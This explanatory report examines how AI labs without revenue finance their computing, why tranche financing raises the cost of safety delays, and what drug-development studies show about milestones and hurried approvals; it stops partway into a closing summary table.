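# Can an AI lab without revenue protect safety while it finances enormous computing bills?

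## What a revenue-free lab is and how it pays for computing

A revenue-free lab is an AI developer that has no meaningful sales and pays its costs with money from investors or donors. Its largest costs are researchers and computing. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the lab has to buy or rent them long before it has anything to sell. Such labs multiplied from 2024, as well-known researchers left OpenAI, Google and Meta to found companies now often called "neolabs". Investors have since put $94.3bn into 119 of them, according to a count by the venture firm Leonis Capital cited in Sina's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese article on how investors price these companies. Most of the 119 had no revenue, and some had no product.

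The same money has to cover safety. Safety spending is what a lab pays for staff, computing and outside testing to find and reduce dangers from its own models. A safety delay is the time a lab holds back training or release so that safety work can finish. A company with paying customers can fund both from sales, but a revenue-free lab draws on a fixed stock of cash. Burn is the cash it spends each month, and runway is the number of months the cash will last, calculated as cash in hand divided by burn. For example, the research firm Sacra describes AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-founded, as depending entirely on a first funding round of $1.03bn lasting until its research becomes something companies will pay for.

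### Which labs still have nothing to sell

In *The Virgin Unicorns*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni listed twelve labs that had raised a total of about $30bn, at a combined valuation of about $127bn, and had almost nothing a customer could buy. Several of the labs' situations have since changed. The best-funded labs stood roughly as follows in late 2026. The figures come from Etzioni, from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* and, for the newest lab, from EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

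| Lab | Money raised | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | $16.2bn | No product on Etzioni's list |
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8bn | No model, product or paper |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6bn | First open model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | over $2bn, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | A model, Inkling, and a tool for adapting models, Tinker |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2bn | Over 5,000 automated research loops run in-house |
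| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | No product |
| AMI Labs | about $1bn | No product |

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a lab without revenue. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that the company had shipped nothing in more than two years, and that a launch rumoured for August 2026 had not happened. Thinking Machines now has things to sell, so it is ceasing to be a revenue-free lab. Reflection is a borderline case. It publishes the weights of its model, Beam 1.0, which are the numbers that make the model work. Anyone can download and run the model, and such a release need not bring in any money.

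### Shares, and shareholders who sell chips

Most of the money comes from equity rounds, in which a lab creates new shares and sells them. Flapping Airplanes, a lab that aims to train AI with less data and computing, sold $1bn of shares in October 2026 at a valuation of $6bn, four times its January valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If the $6bn includes the new cash, the buyers own a sixth of the company. The lab does not have to pay them interest or repay their money by a set date, so a company without sales can fund itself with equity even when it could not make loan payments.

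Investors in start-ups usually take preferred shares. If someone buys the company or it closes, these rank ahead of the ordinary shares that founders and employees hold. Suppose investors paid $1bn for preferred shares that entitle them to their money back first. If the lab is later sold for $1.2bn, they can take $1bn and leave $200m for everyone else. Preferred shares often carry votes and vetoes too.

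The Leonis analysis that Sina published found that investors, with no sales to examine, based the price on the founders, the people willing to join and the other investors willing to buy, so a popular round became a reason for a higher price in the next one. This is fragile funding for a lab because its managers cannot know a year ahead whether investors will still be enthusiastic when the cash runs down, and they have every reason to show progress before then.

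The rounds have also become too large for ordinary venture funds. Etzioni found ten to twenty investors in each, including banks, sovereign wealth funds and technology companies. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, held shares in nine of his twelve labs. It made its largest known investment in a lab of this kind in July 2026, when it announced a stake in Safe Superintelligence that, together with access to its newest chips, would increase the lab's computing by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). The lab then had no revenue and a valuation of $32bn, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5bn. If that figure is right, Nvidia has provided more than half of the money the lab has raised.

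A supplier has its own reasons to invest in a lab. Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips, and Nvidia's investment helps it hold off Google as a rival, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Nvidia also invested in Thinking Machines as part of a partnership under which the lab is to deploy enough Nvidia systems to draw at least one gigawatt of electrical power. Some suppliers invest partly through credits that a lab can spend only on their own chips or cloud services, and FutureSearch allows that newer labs may rely heavily on such credits. A lab can use them to run safety experiments, but not to pay a safety researcher's salary or an outside tester's fee.

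### Computing commitments and current prices

A computing commitment is a contract to pay for chips or cloud capacity over a fixed period, often whether or not the lab uses it. Reflection signed one in June 2026 with SpaceX, which rents out data centres it built for its own AI models. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection pays $150m a month from July 2026 through 2029. The total over those 42 months is $6.3bn, more than Reflection has raised. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has invested $800m in Reflection, which would cover a little over five months of the rent.

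Reflection is committed to paying much less than $6.3bn, because either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. When payments began, it was committed to about six months of payments, or $900m. Since October, it has been committed to about $450m at any given time. SpaceX can also take the chips back on three months' notice. FutureSearch expects that either the lease or its cash burn could force a choice on Reflection before it has a frontier model.

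Companies with large revenues pay far more. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.25bn a month for computing capacity and Google pays it $920m a month, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026). 杨, writing on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*, puts the totals at $45bn for Anthropic and about $30bn for Google by around the middle of 2029, with exit terms like Reflection's. Both companies also have computing from other sources, so these bills are a minimum for what work at the frontier costs. A revenue-free lab that wants to compete there has to bid against companies with customers for the same chips. S&P Global (2026) warned in February that revenue across generative AI would probably never fully catch up with the spending companies had already committed to, and expected more "hollowed-out labs" as a result.

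### Why biotechnology is the nearest precedent

Biotechnology companies have operated without revenue for decades. Roughly 80% of those that listed on the stock market in 2021 had none, by Etzioni's figures. He considers the industry the closest analogy to the new labs because its companies spend years on research, succeed or fail almost completely, and are usually sold to a larger company. He cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotechnology companies that listed between 1997 and 2016, which together created over $100bn of net value for shareholders even though more than half of them failed.

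The industry is also useful as evidence because its research runs through fixed stages. After laboratory and animal tests, a new drug goes through three phases of trials in people:

- Phase I tests safety in a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, and finds a safe range of doses.
- Phase II looks for the right dose and for signs that the drug works, in a larger group of patients.
- Phase III tests benefit and safety on a large scale, sometimes in thousands of patients.

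A regulator then reviews the results. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, cite an analysis of 9,704 projects at 1,779 companies between 2011 and 2020, in which 52% of projects succeeded in Phase I, 29% in Phase II, 58% in Phase III and 91% at the review. At those rates, only about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. The whole path takes over 13 years and costs an estimated $2.6bn per new drug, counting the failures. Da Rin and colleagues also cite a study of 30 companies in which a fifth of the projects that ended between 2013 and 2018 did so for non-technical reasons, such as poor sales prospects and tight budgets.

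The analogy is weaker in two ways that matter for safety. First, biotechnology investors tend to pay in instalments as results come in, whereas Etzioni found that investors in the new AI labs provide one large round of funding based on the founders' careers. Second, a drug company that is short of cash cannot sell its product before the regulator approves it, but an AI lab can often release its product early. According to the Leonis analysis in Sina, AI labs take months to get from a research breakthrough to paying customers, while drug companies and other laboratory-based businesses may need a decade. OpenAI went from no consumer product to over $10bn of revenue within about three years of launching ChatGPT. An AI lab that is short of cash can therefore bring in revenue through an early release, and a safety delay postpones that revenue.

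### An illustrative lab and its runway

This example uses an invented lab whose computing bill is the same size as Reflection's. The lab has $4.0bn in cash, no sales, and the following monthly spending.

| | Total per month | Of which safety |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $150m | $12m |
| Staff and other costs | $30m | $6m |
| Burn | $180m | $18m |

Its runway is $4.0bn divided by $180m, or 22.2 months. Safety takes a tenth of the burn.

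Suppose the managers, worried about money, end all safety spending. Burn falls to $162m and runway rises to 24.7 months, a gain of about 2.5 months. But if the lab has promised to pay $150m a month for chips whether or not it uses them, it saves only the $6m for staff and other costs, and the gain shrinks to about 0.8 months. The lab can still move the $12m of safety computing to training, which gives the training teams nearly 9% more. A safety team may well lose its computing that way, but the pressure then comes more from colleagues who want the chips than from a shortage of cash.

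If the lab keeps its safety staff and they ask for three more months before a release, it must still pay rent and salaries during the delay. A 90-day notice clause like Reflection's would not help, because the notice period would last as long as the delay. The delay would cost $540m, equal to 30 months of the lab's safety budget. Doubling safety spending for as long as the cash lasts would cost less, because the cash would run out only about two months sooner.

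The $540m is the cost of a complete standstill. A lab that holds back one model can put its chips and researchers to work on the next, so some of the money still buys useful research. But the cash runs out on the same date, and the release meant to bring in customers or new investors now comes three months closer to it.

The comparison also depends on the invented figure of a tenth for safety's share of the burn. If the share were a fifth, ending safety work would add up to 5.6 months, and a worried finance director would start to think the cut worthwhile. The two options each add three months when safety takes about 12%. Below that share, a lab with 22 months of cash is under more financial pressure to save time than to cut its safety budget, so it can fund its safety team fully and still lack the money to wait for the team's results.

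The imbalance grows as the cash runs down. With six months of runway left, the illustrative lab would gain at most 20 days by ending all its safety spending, while a three-month delay would use up half its remaining cash.

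## How tranche financing works and what it makes a safety delay cost

The illustrative lab began with its whole $4.0bn in the bank, so only its burn determined when the money would run out. Investors can add another deadline by paying in tranches, which are instalments that a company receives only if it meets stated conditions. *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives a simple example. The investor pays $5m at once, rather than the full $10m, and another $5m if the company later reaches a milestone, such as $10m of annual recurring revenue or approval of a drug.

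When a lab without sales must reach a milestone by a set date to receive its second payment, safety work that delays the result past that date can cost the lab that payment, on top of the money it spends during the delay.

### From signing to the second closing

At signing, the company and its investors agree on the size of the whole round, the share price and the milestone. American lawyers usually start from the model contracts of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture investors. NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2007) had an optional clause for tranches. Once the board or the investors certified that the milestone events had occurred, the clause required the company to sell, and the investors to buy, a fixed number of extra shares on the original terms.

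Other contracts bind only the company. Cynaptec Pharmaceuticals' *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2025), which finances a drug for cluster headaches, leaves the second purchase to the lead investor's discretion. That investor may buy up to ten million more shares, at a price based on a $40m valuation, until 120 days after it receives the final reports from Phase I and a proof-of-concept study. It can therefore see the results before deciding whether to buy at a price agreed before they were known. The investor may decline even if the trials succeed, in which case the company may offer the shares to others at the same price.

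At the first closing, the investors pay the first tranche and receive their shares. The company then spends the money on reaching the milestone. The lawyer Kapen (2025) writes in *Milestone Money* that investors in tranched deals often ask for more frequent reports, comparisons of spending with the budget, and limits on major transactions until the next closing. In an AI lab, a safety team's unplanned request for chips would appear in those reports as an overrun.

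When the company believes it has met the milestone, someone has to certify that it has. Investors often want to approve the result themselves, but founders fear that an investor with second thoughts will find fault with it. According to Kapen, the current model contract suggests certification by the board or an outside party. The parties can still disagree about what the milestone means. A revenue target might mean cash collected or one quarter's sales multiplied by four, and a score on an AI test depends on how much computing the model may use per question. Foley & Lardner raises a harder case, in which the investors' own vetoes prevent the company from reaching the target.

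At the second closing, the investors pay the rest. They may have a last chance to refuse, because the company usually has to repeat its formal statements about its condition, and some may no longer be true. Kapen prefers that the company repeat only the basic ones, such as those about who owns its shares and its intellectual property.

The model contract includes an optional penalty for investors that fail to pay, which converts their preferred shares into ordinary ones. *Smarter, Faster, Stronger* (Waxman, Goldman and Thiret, 2018) describes an earlier version that also let the other investors buy the defaulter's portion, so the company could still raise the full amount. But that version let investors end their duty to pay if the company sold itself, listed on the stock market or became insolvent before the closing. On such terms, a lab that runs out of cash before it meets its milestone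 cannot count on receiving the tranche.

*The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) explains that if the company misses the milestone, the investors owe nothing more unless both sides agree on new terms. According to Kapen, the original contract can soften this with part payment, an extension or a set period for renegotiation. Kapen's example of what the most founder-friendly deals offer is a 60-day grace period, which would not cover a three-month safety delay.

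Lenders use tranches too, and sometimes make them available only for a limited period. Cartesian Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, arranged loans of up to $150m and received $50m at once. It can draw another $25m between 1 January and 1 December 2027 if it has met specified clinical milestones, but it loses access to that money if a delay pushes the milestones past the deadline.

### Milestone financing and round financing

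The contracts described so far use milestone financing. The first contract states what the company must achieve, and in the standard form the investor must pay if the company achieves it. In round financing, the investor pays for one stage without committing to fund the next, and the company negotiates a new deal when it needs more money.

Milestone financing protects the company against what economists call hold-up. An investor who knows that a company is nearly out of cash can demand a better price even if the research has gone well, and a binding promise at a fixed price removes that threat. But the parties have to choose the target and the date when they know least about how the research will go. Round financing lets them consider what has happened since, including a good reason for being late, but it leaves the company open to hold-up in every round.

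If a lab financed in rounds wants three more months for safety work, it can explain the delay to investors, who are free to accept the explanation. A lab with milestone financing has a firm claim to the money only until the milestone date passes. After that, it has to bargain like any other company short of cash.

Bienz and Hirsch studied the contracts of 290 German companies. They found that the parties wrote more complete contracts when they expected the founder to have little bargaining power later, but only as far as they could predict the work. Both findings may help explain why Etzioni saw single large rounds at the new AI labs. Drug development has fixed phases that make natural milestones, whereas nobody can list in advance the steps to a new kind of AI. Founders courted by many investors can also refuse conditions.

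A lab that receives a whole round at once must still show the next investors what they want to see before its cash runs out. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), who examined the contracts of American venture capital firms, describe such companies as implicitly staged, because they will need more money before they can list on the stock market. Some contracts reduce the risk that existing investors will drop out of a later round by including a pay-to-play clause, which takes rights away from shareholders who do. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) found such a clause in 11.1% of the law firm's deals, the highest share since the series began in 2014.

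### The investor's option to stop

Investors pay in stages mainly because this lets them stop. Suppose that the illustrative lab's $4.0bn was the first tranche of a $9bn round, and that the other $5bn is due after 18 months. The research has an 80% chance of success. If it succeeds and the investor has paid both tranches, the investor's stake is worth $11bn. If it fails, the stake is worth $1bn when the investor has paid everything, and nothing when the investor has stopped after the first tranche. Leaving interest aside, the expected profit is:

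- **All at once:** 0.8 × $11bn + 0.2 × $1bn − $9bn = $0
- **In two tranches:** 0.8 × ($11bn − $5bn) − $4bn = $800m

The option is worth $800m because, in one case out of five, the investor saves $4bn by keeping $5bn and giving up a stake worth $1bn.

The option also lets riskier projects raise money. An investor who has to pay everything at once needs at least an 80% chance of success to break even, but 67% is enough if the investor pays in tranches. A lab with a 70% chance would therefore find no backer for a single payment of $9bn but could raise the same sum in two tranches.

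The calculation assumes that the investor can tell success from failure at month 18, and founders have a reason to make that difficult. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models an investor who can abandon a project after seeing interim results. The founder responds with "window dressing", making short-term performance look better than it is so that the investor will continue. If the illustrative lab's managers could disguise half of all failures, the investor would stop in only one case in ten, and the option would be worth $400m instead of $800m.

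The form of the investment can reduce the founder's temptation to exaggerate results. According to *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), the founder will always exaggerate if the investor holds a plain mixture of debt and shares. Convertible debt works better because the investor can exchange it for shares. Exaggerating the results still makes liquidation less likely, but it also makes the investor more likely to convert, which leaves the founder with less of the profit. Similar securities are already standard, since Kaplan and Stromberg found convertible preferred shares in 204 of the 213 American investments they examined. The remedy would therefore be easy to adopt, but it works only on founders who care how the profit is divided. A founder who mainly wants to keep the lab open would still exaggerate.

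Bienz and Hirsch add that window dressing is more likely when the available information is soft, and that staging is most useful for companies with soft information. An AI lab that has not yet released a product is such a company. Its managers can tune a model to a particular test or show only the model's best demonstrations. They also have a reason not to look hard for dangers before certification, because a worrying finding is a bad interim result.

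A related problem arises even if nobody exaggerates. When a contract rewards only one of several tasks, people put their effort into that one, and Kaplan and Stromberg cite theoretical work recommending weaker incentives in such cases. A milestone for a model's abilities rewards the training team's work but not the safety team's. Investors seem to recognize the general problem. In volatile industries with heavy research spending, the contracts in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample tied founders' shares less to explicit targets and more to how long the founders stayed.

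### How common tranches are

Kaplan and Stromberg's sample covers 213 investments in 119 companies between 1987 and 1999. Investors held back part of the committed money in 14.6% of the rounds, and in 20.4% of companies' first venture capital rounds. In two cases they paid only 5% at the closing. The most common condition for releasing the withheld money was an action, such as hiring a chief executive or finishing a business plan. Results such as completed clinical tests or an approved patent were rarer conditions. A company can usually hire someone by a given date if it tries, so required actions like this put less pressure on research than required results would. About 55% of all the conditions in the contracts, excluding those on founders' shares, had a set time horizon, typically 12 to 18 months from the closing.

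In Germany, milestones became more common when money was scarce. Bienz and Hirsch found some form of staging in 70% of their observations between 1991 and 2004. The share of staged deals that used milestones, alone or together with separate rounds, rose from 14% before 1998 to 53% after the technology boom ended in 2000. If AI investment follows the same pattern, labs will face more milestones in a downturn, when a lost tranche is hardest to replace.

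The most recent figures come from Cooley, which reports on the financings that it handles. Investors split 31.7% of its 41 life science deals into tranches in the third quarter of 2026, up from 28% of 25 deals in the second quarter. Cooley's *Q4 2025 Venture Financing Report* gives 26% of 50 deals for the third quarter of 2025 and 23.6% of 55 for the fourth. Each of those quarters had 13 tranched deals except the second quarter of 2026, which had seven, so the rising percentage is weak evidence of a trend. The median life science round in the latest quarter was also only $20.7m, and the illustrative lab's second tranche would be about 240 times that.

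Tranches are now easier to use outside the life sciences. The NVCA's model contract had its optional tranche clause by 2007 and a fuller version in 2018. A later revision deleted milestone closings from the standard contract and left them to a separate life science version, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. In October 2025, the NVCA put tranche mechanics back into its model documents (NVCA, 2025). Foley & Lardner reports, from its own experience, that tranches are spreading from late-stage life science deals to early technology deals, and that disputes over them are increasing. The new text covers payments that depend on time as well as on milestones, and a safety delay does not endanger a payment that depends only on a date.

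### The price of a three-month delay

By month 18, when the $5bn is due, the illustrative lab has spent $3.24bn of its first $4.0bn. It has $760m left, enough for 4.2 months. A safety delay of d months then costs:

**burn × d + (fall in the chance of meeting the milestone) × (loss from missing it)**

The first part is the money the lab spends while it waits. The second is the effect of the tranche. Assume that the lab has an 80% chance of meeting the milestone on time, that a three-month delay cuts this to 60%, and that a miss costs the existing owners $2bn. They would lose that much if, for example, they had to give up an extra tenth of a lab worth $20bn in order to get the $5bn after all. The delay costs:

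3 × $180m + (0.80 − 0.60) × $2bn = $540m + $400m = **$940m**

The milestone makes the delay cost 74% more, and the total would fund the lab's whole safety programme for 52 months.

In the option example, the lab missed its milestone because the research had failed, whereas here the research is sound but the result is late. The investor still wants a larger stake in the lab, but no longer has to buy at the agreed price and can demand better terms. Most of the $2bn is therefore a transfer from the existing owners to the provider of the new money, which may well be the investor who set the deadline. That investor has little reason to grant more time unless the contract already extends the deadline for safety work.

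The total depends heavily on the assumptions. The following table changes one or two at a time.

| Assumption | Burn | Expected loss from a miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $540m | $400m | $940m |
| No milestone | $540m | $0 | $540m |
| Half the spending during the delay goes to useful work on the next model | $270m | $400m | $670m |
| A miss costs $1bn | $540m | $200m | $740m |
| A miss costs $5bn | $540m | $1bn | $1.54bn |
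| The chance falls only to 75% | $540m | $100m | $640m |
| The chance falls to 20% | $540m | $1.2bn | $1.74bn |
| One month's delay, and the chance falls to 75% | $180m | $100m | $280m |

The fall in the chance of meeting the date matters most, and it depends on how close the lab is to that date. Suppose the managers know they will finish in month 16. A delay of one or two months costs only the burn, at $180m a month. A third month makes them miss the date, so that month alone costs $2.18bn. Safety work early in the 18 months is cheap because the lab still has time to catch up. But a team can't test a finished model until it exists, so the most informative tests tend to come when delay is most expensive. The best evidence on whether managers respond to such dates comes from drug companies.

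The loss from a miss can also grow with the delay. If the lab spends three months past month 18 on safety work, it has $220m left, enough for about five weeks. Potential investors will know this and can push the price down further. A lab with several years of cash could wait for a better offer, and its owners would lose much less than $2bn.

Suppose that a serious accident after release would cost the owners $10bn. For three months of safety work to be worth its cost to them, it would have to cut the chance of the accident by at least 5.4 percentage points without the milestone, or 9.4 points with it. This calculation includes harm to people outside the company only if the lab would have to pay for it, so the owners' threshold is higher than the public's would be.

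The milestone can also give existing shareholders as much reason as the training teams to want the safety team's chips. Each percentage point added to the chance of meeting the milestone is worth $20m to these shareholders. If moving the safety team's computing to training raised that chance by three points, the move would be worth $60m to them and require no extra cash.

### When stopping a project makes it safer

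An investor who stops a failing project can also prevent harm. In the illustrative lab, the $5bn would pay for nearly 28 more months of work. If it is clear after the first 18 months that the lab cannot control its models, or that its approach does not work, an investor who withholds the money ends training runs that had little to offer and might have done damage. Managers who had received the whole $9bn at the start could continue anyway.

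How much this helps depends on what the milestone measures. If it measures how capable the model is, the investor would stop funding the labs least able to build a dangerous model, while a lab with a powerful model and poor safety work would still receive its $5bn. Tranches also allow weaker projects to start, like the lab with a 70% chance of success that could not have raised its money in one payment. Three in ten such labs would fail and stop at month 18, and the other seven would continue.

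How a lab stops also matters. A lab that misses its milestone has 4.2 months of cash left and a strong reason to release whatever it has built. The public is safer only if the lab shuts down or sells itself in an orderly way and keeps its models secure throughout.

The incentive changes if the milestone includes a safety result, such as passing an outside test for dangerous abilities. Suppose the lab would have a 60% chance of passing now and an 80% chance after three more months of safety work, and that the deadline allows the extra time. The second part of the formula then becomes a gain of $400m, and the delay costs $140m instead of $940m. If founders choose the test and run it themselves, they can make a safety result look better than it is as easily as any other result, so the gain in safety depends on an examiner they do not control.

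## What milestones and deadlines did to drug development

Drug companies have worked towards milestones for decades, and public registers and commercial databases record when their drugs entered trials, failed or reached the market. Economists and political scientists have used these records to study what people do when money or reputation depends on a result or a date. Several studies found that this pressure made drug development more wasteful. The evidence that it made drugs more dangerous is weaker and concerns the regulators who approve drugs more than the companies that develop them.

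### Bonuses for moving drugs forward

Many large drug companies pay their managers partly for getting drugs into the next phase of trials. In Da Rin and colleagues' sample, the share of companies that counted research goals towards executives' variable pay rose from about 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. These goals determined about a quarter of variable pay at the companies that used them. Amgen's goals for 2020 accounted for 30% of the annual bonus, with 10% for advancing early drugs and 20% for important trials and regulatory filings.

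The sample covers 42 of the 50 largest drug companies, which pay for about 70% of the industry's research worldwide. The researchers followed 3,802 projects between 2006 and 2020, counting each use of a drug against a particular disease as one project. They counted a project as successful in a phase if it moved on to the next one, and as failed if the company suspended it or it took more than one and a half times as long as usual.

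Large companies invent some drugs themselves and license others, buying the right to develop a drug that another company, often a start-up, has discovered. About 13.6% of licensed drugs got through every phase and the final review, compared with 5.3% of in-house drugs. Some of this gap had nothing to do with bonuses. Companies chose promising drugs to license, and their contracts made it harder to drop a drug for business reasons, since a seller may sue a buyer that neglects a drug until it misses its milestones. Da Rin and colleagues therefore checked whether the gap was wider at companies that paid for progress, after allowing for disease, type of drug, company and year.

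The gap was wider in Phase II. In Phases I and III, the bonuses had no consistent effect, and in some of the calculations they narrowed the gap. Da Rin and colleagues attribute this to the project team knowing things its superiors do not. A drug enters Phase I on the basis of standard animal data. Before Phase III, many people examine the earlier results, because there are a lot of them and the next trial will cost about $310m. A Phase II trial costs about $70m, and the team proposing it may be the only people who know how weak the early evidence is. Most drugs fail in Phase II, so nobody is likely to blame the team for another failure.

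The timing supports this explanation. The Phase II gap showed no clear trend before companies introduced the bonuses. It widened afterwards, while licensed drugs succeeded about as often as before. Companies also kept about one more in-house project going after four years and about two more after nine, where the median company had six. That count covers all phases, so it does not prove that the additional projects were the ones failing in Phase II.

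AstraZeneca found a similar problem in its own records. Of 28 projects that failed in Phase II because the drug did not work well enough, five had entered the phase on weak evidence. The company's researchers suggested that yearly targets for the number of projects had encouraged teams to advance them. "If you reward progression, you will get progression," said Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK.

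Annual cash bonuses accounted for most of the effect, while share awards that managers receive over several years accounted for little. A tranche that depends on a result within 18 months is closer to the annual bonus. But companies chose when to introduce these schemes, so another change at the same time could explain part of the result. The managers also worked for companies with large sales, so they risked a bonus rather than the company's survival.

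### Replacing a failed drug in a hurry

A company can also feel rushed when no contract sets a date. *Rushed Innovation* (Hermosilla, 2021) examines what large drug companies do after a drug fails in Phase III and leaves a sudden gap in their future sales. The sample covers about 400 such failures at 20 of the largest companies between 2000 and 2015.

Companies roughly doubled their licensing in the year after a Phase III failure, even though a single deal normally takes most of a year or longer to negotiate. The drugs they licensed that year were about 10% less likely to reach the market than drugs they licensed under normal conditions. The exact date of a failure depends on accidents such as how quickly patients join the trial, so Hermosilla could treat the failures almost as a natural experiment.

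The experiment provides stronger evidence that companies hurried than it does about why the drugs did worse. Hermosilla's further analysis points to the end of the deal, when the two sides settle the contract. In *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020), a summary for industry readers, Hermosilla suggests that rushed negotiators leave unresolved issues that later cause disputes, and that companies may also have checked the drugs less carefully.

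An AI lab that has missed a milestone would negotiate under greater pressure than Hermosilla's large companies, which had revenue from other drugs. The illustrative lab has 4.2 months of cash left at that point. If haste produces loose contracts, the safety terms could easily be loose too, because neither side needs them to close the deal.

### Unusually good results from smaller companies

If managers exaggerate their results to keep investors paying, as Cornelli and Yosha's model predicts, trial results should show signs of it. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for those signs in 12,621 p-values from the main outcomes of 4,977 Phase II and Phase III trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register of trials. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed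 if the drug were no better than what researchers compared it with. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

When researchers adjust their analyses until their results are just significant, p-values cluster slightly below 5%. Such clusters exist in academic journals in several fields, but Adda and colleagues found none in the register and concluded that companies were not manipulating results on a wide scale.

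Adda and colleagues found more significant results in Phase III than they expected. In company-funded trials, 45.7% of Phase II results and 70.6% of Phase III results were significant. In trials funded by universities and public agencies, the share was about 35% in both phases. One innocent explanation is that companies take only their best drugs into Phase III. To test this, Adda and colleagues matched Phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how much a good Phase II result raised the chance that a company would continue, then calculated how many significant Phase III results this selection would produce.

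For the ten companies with the largest revenues, the share of significant results rose by 21.9 percentage points between the phases. Selection explained all but 3.4 points of that rise, and the remainder could be due to chance. For all other companies, the share rose by 25.8 points, of which selection left 18.4 unexplained. The number of their Phase III results also jumped at the 5% significance threshold, which suggests that some of these companies did not report disappointing results. The trials' secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no such jump and a much smaller excess.

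The smaller companies also moved drugs into Phase III more often than the largest companies did, especially after weak Phase II results. The economists Guedj and Scharfstein found a similar difference between young and mature companies.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to examining companies without revenue, but it does not isolate them. Its "small" group includes every company outside the top ten, some of which have large sales. The difference held when Adda and colleagues separated large companies from small ones in 56 different ways, but none of these used a company's age or cash. The unexplained part of the difference also depends on the assumption that drugs perform about as well in Phase III as in comparable Phase II trials. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies have more to gain from a good result and less reputation to lose, but leave that explanation for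 others to test.

### Regulators working to a deadline

The studies that measured harm to patients looked at the people who approve drugs. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has aimed to finish nine out of ten reviews by a set deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and fell to ten after 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing fees that paid for its staff.

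*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed that reviewers responded to these target dates. Its timing data cover 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak, and there was no such peak before the targets existed.

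Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The researchers suggest that reviewers ran short of time for the final stage, when they settle the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

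Other researchers dispute these results. The FDA found mistakes in an earlier version that Carpenter published in 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, after correction, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others, so a few classification errors can change the result considerably. Carpenter replied that many warnings were missing from the FDA's own records.

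The 2012 study drew a similar challenge. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the study's data and accounted for other differences between the drugs. They found the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the corrections to the 2008 study show that the data did contain errors.

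*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studied a different kind of deadline in a much larger sample of 3,312 approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators granted 18.64% of them in December, more than twice the share in an average month, although no agency had a year-end quota. Approvals also rose in the US in the week before Thanksgiving and in Asia in the week before the Lunar New Year, but neither region's approvals rose before the other's holiday. Reviewers most likely wanted to finish pending work before a break.

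Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and the European Union. The number of reports per drug was higher still in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more novel, or that companies had timed their applications to reach a busy reviewer.

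Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure starts from 77 December approvals a year with about 1,200 reports each. A 20% increase adds about 18,500 reports, and 7.6% of US reports involve a death. The calculation assumes the drug caused these deaths, but a report shows only that someone suspected it. The calculation also leaves out patients whom the drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues accept that faster approval could be good overall if regulators are usually too cautious, but that would not justify being less cautious in December.

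Drug development can sometimes be sped up without compromising safety. Since 2012, the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme has given companies guidance from senior reviewers throughout the development of promising drugs for serious conditions. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a summary of the research by the think tank ITIF, reports that the programme shortened the time to market while maintaining safety standards. It did so by giving each drug more expert attention early on, whereas a deadline limits the attention reviewers can give a drug at the end.

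The following table shows whose behaviour each study observed.

| Study | People under pressure | Source of the pressure | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
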